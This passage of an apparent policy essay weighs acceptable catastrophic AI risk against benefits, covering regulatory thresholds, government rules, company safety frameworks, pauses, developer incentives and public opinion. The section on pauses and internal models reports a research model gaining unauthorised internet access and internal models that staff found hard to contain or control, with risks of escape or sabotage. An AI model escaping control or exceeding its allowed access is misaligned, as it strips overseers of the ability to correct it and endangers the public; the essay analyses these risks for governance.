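| Ceiling with cost-benefit below it | Is the risk below the ceiling, and has the developer taken every reasonable precaution? | Stop |
| Added risk | Does the system add little to the danger from rivals' systems? | Release |

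*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) looks at how other industries choose between such tests. British nuclear regulation, for example, applies a cost-benefit test below a fixed limit on risk. A plant is unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below one in a million. In between, the operator must keep adding safety measures until their cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

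That wording favours safety more than an ordinary cost-benefit test does. Suppose the developer in the example has cut the risk to 0.005%, or 400,000 expected deaths. Another month of testing would halve that risk, but the delay would lead to 500,000 deaths. Under an ordinary test, the developer would skip the extra month because it would cause 2.5 times as many deaths as it prevents. If "grossly" means more than three times, the developer must do the testing.

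Nuclear risk limits would be very hard for AI to meet. The LEAP experts' median forecast is a 10% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid, or about 0.14% a year. If the catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of people, each person's yearly risk of dying in it would be 0.014%, which is above the British ceiling. If it killed everyone, the risk would be 14 times the ceiling.

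Limits on accidents that kill many people at once vary much more. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable frequency ranges from once in a million years to once in 100 billion years, depending on the country and the industry. If the acceptable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, even the most lenient of these limits would allow human extinction only once in about 8 trillion years. Nobody could show that an advanced AI system meets that standard, so requiring it would amount to banning such systems.

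Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators have copied their limits from other industries. Few have compared costs and benefits systematically, but shipping regulators estimated how much benefit aviation provides for each expected death and applied the same ratio to ships, using company revenue to measure benefit. For AI, revenue would leave out much of what optimists hope for, such as scientific discoveries that anyone can use.

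The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who will take it, with no fixed limit on the risk. The manufacturer has to supply the evidence. The FDA can approve a cancer drug that kills some patients, but a vaccine for healthy children has to be far safer. In 1999 an American manufacturer withdrew a rotavirus vaccine that caused a dangerous bowel blockage in roughly one infant in 10,000. Rotavirus killed a few dozen American children a year but hundreds of thousands in poorer countries, where the same vaccine might well have been worth using.

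Regulators can make such distinctions because one group of patients can take a drug while another declines it. An AI catastrophe would also harm people who did not want the benefits, which is why critics demand their consent. Drug regulators also have trial results before they decide. A cost-benefit test for superintelligence would have no such results and no way to limit the risks to people who accept them.

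### The trouble with counting only added risk

The added-risk test is the most convenient for a developer with competitors. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies measure added risk from different starting points, including human performance, their own previous model and a competitor's model. Because the starting point moves, total risk can grow without any single release failing the test. If each release is allowed to add 10% to the existing risk, the total can grow tenfold after about 24 releases. Koessler and colleagues argue that each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

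Anyone who counts only the risk a new system adds should also count only the benefit it adds. In the example, the new system adds 0.005 percentage points of risk, or 400,000 expected deaths, and would save 6 million lives. If rivals' systems would save 5.8 million of those people anyway, the new one saves only 200,000 more, and releasing it does more harm than good.

Added risk also depends on who gains access. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the release of a system whose parameters anyone can download. The model assumes that if a developer withholds the system, well-funded attackers need about 1.05 years on average to obtain a substitute, and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one, so immediate release gives new access to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders. But it also gives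 nearly the full power of the technology to amateurs who have almost no other route to it, and nobody can recall the system afterwards. Commey finds that the best policy depends strongly on assumptions such as the waiting times. The model is therefore most useful for identifying what a company should measure before it claims that a release adds little risk.

### What governments require

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He argued that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He did not dismiss every safety concern, but he said people should be suspicious when large companies ask for safety rules, because the rules may protect those companies from competitors.

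*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, likewise presumes the benefits of AI, so people who want a restriction have to justify it. The plan tells agencies to remove rules that hinder AI and to consider a state's AI regulations when awarding some federal funds. It also recommends testing the most advanced models for national security dangers and funding research on how to understand and control these models. It doesn't estimate the benefits or the chance of a catastrophe.

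In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A year later, AI developers' main legal duties on catastrophic risk in the United States still come from state laws. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged strong federal legislation much more likely after the Democrats won the midterm elections, though any such bill would need Trump's signature.

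California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The law sets no maximum risk, so a company that openly accepted a high risk and followed its own framework would apparently comply.

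New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this clause. American courts often judge whether a risk is reasonable by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, so the clause could have led them to apply a cost-benefit test to AI.

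Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised, but that doesn't establish whether the promise was adequate.

The European Union's AI Act requires more justification. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The accompanying code of practice calls for them to set criteria for acceptable risk, leave a safety margin for errors in their tests, and report their reasons for going ahead. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave out the safety margin. Developers still choose the criteria, though the EU's AI Office can challenge them.

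Under the EU AI Act, risks are mostly judged against a standard of acceptability rather than against benefits. One exception is that officials deciding whether police may use live facial recognition must consider how much harm would result from not using it. The Act has no similar requirement to consider what people would lose if a powerful general-purpose model arrived late.

Since 2023, China has required many providers of generative AI to pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public, under rules that give development and security equal emphasis. These assessments deal largely with content, not the risk of human extinction. On November 3, 2026, the country's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards that cover the whole life of a system, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. An essay that month in Qiushi, the Communist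 Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a World Internet Conference report also from November, gives more detail on what such standards might contain. It recommends matching safeguards to the type of harm. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it says developers should test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut the system down. For frequent harms that spread fast, it mainly recommends a quick response. The report doesn't represent any government's position, and it leaves out military AI, where the pressure to accept risk may be greatest.

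| Government | Who sets the limit on catastrophic risk | Where benefits enter | Who must make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Nobody, for AI in general | As the starting presumption | Whoever wants a restriction |
| California, New York and Illinois | Each developer, in its own framework | At the developer's discretion | The developer must disclose its approach, and the state must prove a breach |
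| European Union | Each developer, subject to official review | Rarely, and mostly outside the test | The developer |
| China | Officials, though not yet with a published figure | As a national goal alongside security | The provider, before public release |

None of these governments has said what chance of a catastrophe it would accept. In the United States and Europe, limits on acceptable risk come largely from the companies' own documents.

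### What companies promise

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Most have since relied on capability thresholds, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. A model that reaches one needs extra safeguards. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but Koessler and colleagues note that reaching a capability threshold shows mainly that a harm is possible, not how likely it is.

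Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first set a limit on acceptable risk and then use it to help choose capability thresholds. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder to declare a risk acceptable later. It also gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates, so regulators would need to check them. For now, Koessler and colleagues think these estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit.

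Few companies have followed this advice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 4% for how well it had set a risk tolerance, because the company promised only to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level. Companies also tend to judge each danger separately. American rocket regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three launch hazards, but later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. AI companies have no comparable limit on total risk, so several individually acceptable risks could add up to an unacceptable total.

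Anthropic considers benefits in its decisions most explicitly. In its earlier policy, it promised to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. The version in force since July 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), instead requires regular Risk Reports that explain whether the benefits justify the risks. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

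This is the reasoning in Tan's model, where holding back saves nobody because a rival deploys an equally dangerous system. It is reasonable when that assumption is true, but a company that wants to continue has an interest in believing it. As some protection against this, Anthropic requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to approve any decision to proceed in which added risk plays a major role. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the reports also let Anthropic warn that the industry's total risk is unacceptable even as it goes ahead.

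Anthropic also promises to delay in two situations involving AI that could automate AI research. It will wait for a strong safety argument if it has a clear lead, and it will match its competitors' precautions if every competitor has strong ones. These promises don't cover a close race with at least one careless rival, which may well be the most likely case. Anthropic says it might still pause in that case. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the new policy broke promises that many people had relied on.

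The benefits claimed in these reports are harder to check than the risks. According to its table of contents, one of Anthropic's Risk Reports spends about four pages on the benefits of Anthropic being a frontier company, and less than one page on the overall assessment and the comparison of risks with benefits. The listed benefits include informing the world about AI and making safety practices workable. These benefits may be real, but they depend on how governments and Anthropic's competitors respond, and a company can easily overrate its own good influence.

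OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has relied more on fixed rules. In its April 2025 version, a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. But *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported that OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. OpenAI promised to remain more protective than the rival, but the rival's behaviour could still lower OpenAI's standard. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit Californian and European law, and said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation.

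The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also relies on critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to deploy it. In its 2018 AI principles, Google promised to proceed "only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues consider this threshold very vague because its effect depends entirely on how Google applies it.

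Safety cases come from industries with mature technology. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases are less valuable when dangers are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, and that they can't rule out unknown risks. A safety case for a superintelligence would depend largely on arguments about how a new kind of system will behave, whereas one for an aircraft can draw on evidence from decades of crashes.

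In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei favours starting with laws that require transparency and adding stricter rules as evidence of specific dangers appears. He wants regulation to be simple and no more burdensome than necessary. This approach avoids giving up benefits because of imagined dangers, but it works only if clear evidence appears before a catastrophe. He also reports that filters against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some Anthropic models, one of the few published figures for what a company pays to reduce a catastrophic risk.

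### Pauses and models that stay inside

In August 2026, OpenAI found that an unreleased model called Astra presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which it had promised in its risk framework to pause development. It stopped some of the work for two weeks, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described as the company's first pause over safety concerns. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

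A few days before OpenAI announced this pause, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page Risk Report. Neither company stopped altogether, but the 20% figure in the headline suggests that OpenAI was willing to give up substantial computing power for safety.

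OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it says this pause covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI has also adopted safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

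A short pause like this is easy to justify. If it delayed superintelligence by the full 11 days, and superintelligence would prevent nine in ten deaths, as Bostrom hopes, the delay would lead to about 1.7 million more deaths. Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.02 percentage points saves about as many lives in expectation, so even on these assumptions, which favor the case against pausing, the pause was worthwhile if it lowered the risk by slightly more than that.

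A company that decides not to release a model can still use it internally. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic revealed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, its strongest public model at the time, and planned to use it only internally. The public gets few direct benefits from such a model but still bears any risk that it escapes or sabotages research. State laws and company policies have focused less on internal use than on release, although Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internal use.

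Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

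Anthropic's reply is correct, and it weakens the case for any policy that checks models only before release. If the most dangerous period begins when a system first runs inside the company, much of the risk has already been taken by the time of release, so the important decisions are whether to train the system and whether to let it work unsupervised.

### Who gains and who pays

The people who make these decisions don't share in the benefits and harms in the same proportions as everyone else. In Commey's model, a private laboratory weighs its profit against only its own share of the harm. The table applies this idea to the gamble from the tail-risk discussion, which is worth +100 to the world if AI is benign and −1,000 if it is dangerous. The shares are illustrative.

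| Who decides | Share of the gain | Share of the harm | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everything | 100% | 100% | 9.1% |
| Developer | 10% | 1% | 50% |
| Developer with less to lose | 10% | 0.1% | 91% |
| Official who gets blame but little credit | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |

A developer can accept far too much risk even if it means well and estimates the risk correctly. If it bore 10% of the harm as well as 10% of the gain, its limit on acceptable risk would be the same as the world's. Legal liability for damage brings its limit closer to the world's, but only up to the value of the company. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of public trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. At $10 million per life, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, nearly six times as much, and no court could collect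 damages after human extinction.

Developers would die in a global catastrophe too, which gives them an incentive to be cautious. But a founder can lose only their own life, while success could bring them an enormous fortune and a place in history. Amodei himself lists AI companies among the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and calls AI "such a glittering prize" that people will find it very hard to restrain. Selling shares to the public probably increases the pressure to take risks, because investors can limit their losses from one company's failure by owning shares in others, though this doesn't protect them from a catastrophe.

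Outside reviewers can help if they get enough evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, and that most of the relevant tests had become too easy to be informative. The employees may well have been right, but they worked for the company whose plans depended on the answer. As of August, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of the new Risk Report but had not used it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thinks it should next time, though he also praises Anthropic for disclosing so much that it could have kept private.

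### The harm nobody sees

Public officials can be biased towards too much caution because the people killed by a product they approve can be identified and reported in the news, while hardly anybody knows who would have been saved by a product they delayed. In 1981, the FDA approved a drug for heart attack survivors and said it could save thousands of American lives a year. Critics asked how many people had died while the agency was deciding.

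Excessive caution can also follow a disaster. Japan shut down its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and electricity prices rose. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices led people to heat their homes less, and that this caused more deaths than the accident itself. An AI regulator that blocked a wide range of medical systems after one frightening incident could make the same mistake on a larger scale.

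The bias is not inevitable, though. AIDS patients in the late 1980s knew what they stood to lose from delays, organised, and pushed the FDA to make experimental drugs available sooner. People who might benefit from a future AI cure find it harder to organise because the cure doesn't exist yet. A regulator could partly correct for this by publishing estimates of both the risk and the deaths that each month of delay would cause.

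Fear of blame also does little to make officials guard against human extinction, because nobody would survive to blame them. It makes them most careful about visible, moderate harms, such as deaths caused by a chatbot's advice. They could therefore regulate ordinary AI too strictly and the most powerful systems too loosely. Separate rules for the two would reduce both errors.

### What the public would accept

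In two 2025 surveys, most American adults favored caution in developing AI. Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. About 80% said yes, and 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. In a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute that autumn, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

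These answers show which direction people prefer but not how much risk they would accept. Neither question mentioned a specific chance of catastrophe or the deaths that delay might cause. People would tend to say that almost any technology should be proven safe first. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, but Gallup's result suggests that the wording of the institute's question alone does not explain its findings.

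Older research on other technologies tried to quantify how much risk people accept in return for benefits. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr compared death rates with the benefits of activities such as flying and skiing. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from ones imposed on them, and that the acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit. Doubling the benefit would make eight times the risk acceptable. Starr's method assumed that people approve of the risks they tolerate. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly what risks they found acceptable. Respondents wanted most technologies to be safer than they were, but still tolerated more risk from those they found more beneficial.

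Both results suggest that people would take AI's benefits into account, and would be much stricter about a danger that others impose on them than about one they choose. Neither result shows how much stricter they would be. Starr's rule comes from risks that kill a few people at a time, and nobody knows whether it holds for a risk that could kill everyone.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and more than 100,000 other people. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The first condition puts the whole burden of proof on developers, as a strong precautionary principle would. The second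 gives the public a say, and people who want the benefits could use it to argue for lifting the prohibition.

The two conditions answer the complaint that developers judge their own risks, but neither takes into account the deaths that occur while the prohibition lasts. They also leave unclear how much scientists can disagree and still have a consensus. If a tenth of experts always remained opposed, the statement could mean either a long delay or a permanent ban, which would affect people alive today very differently.
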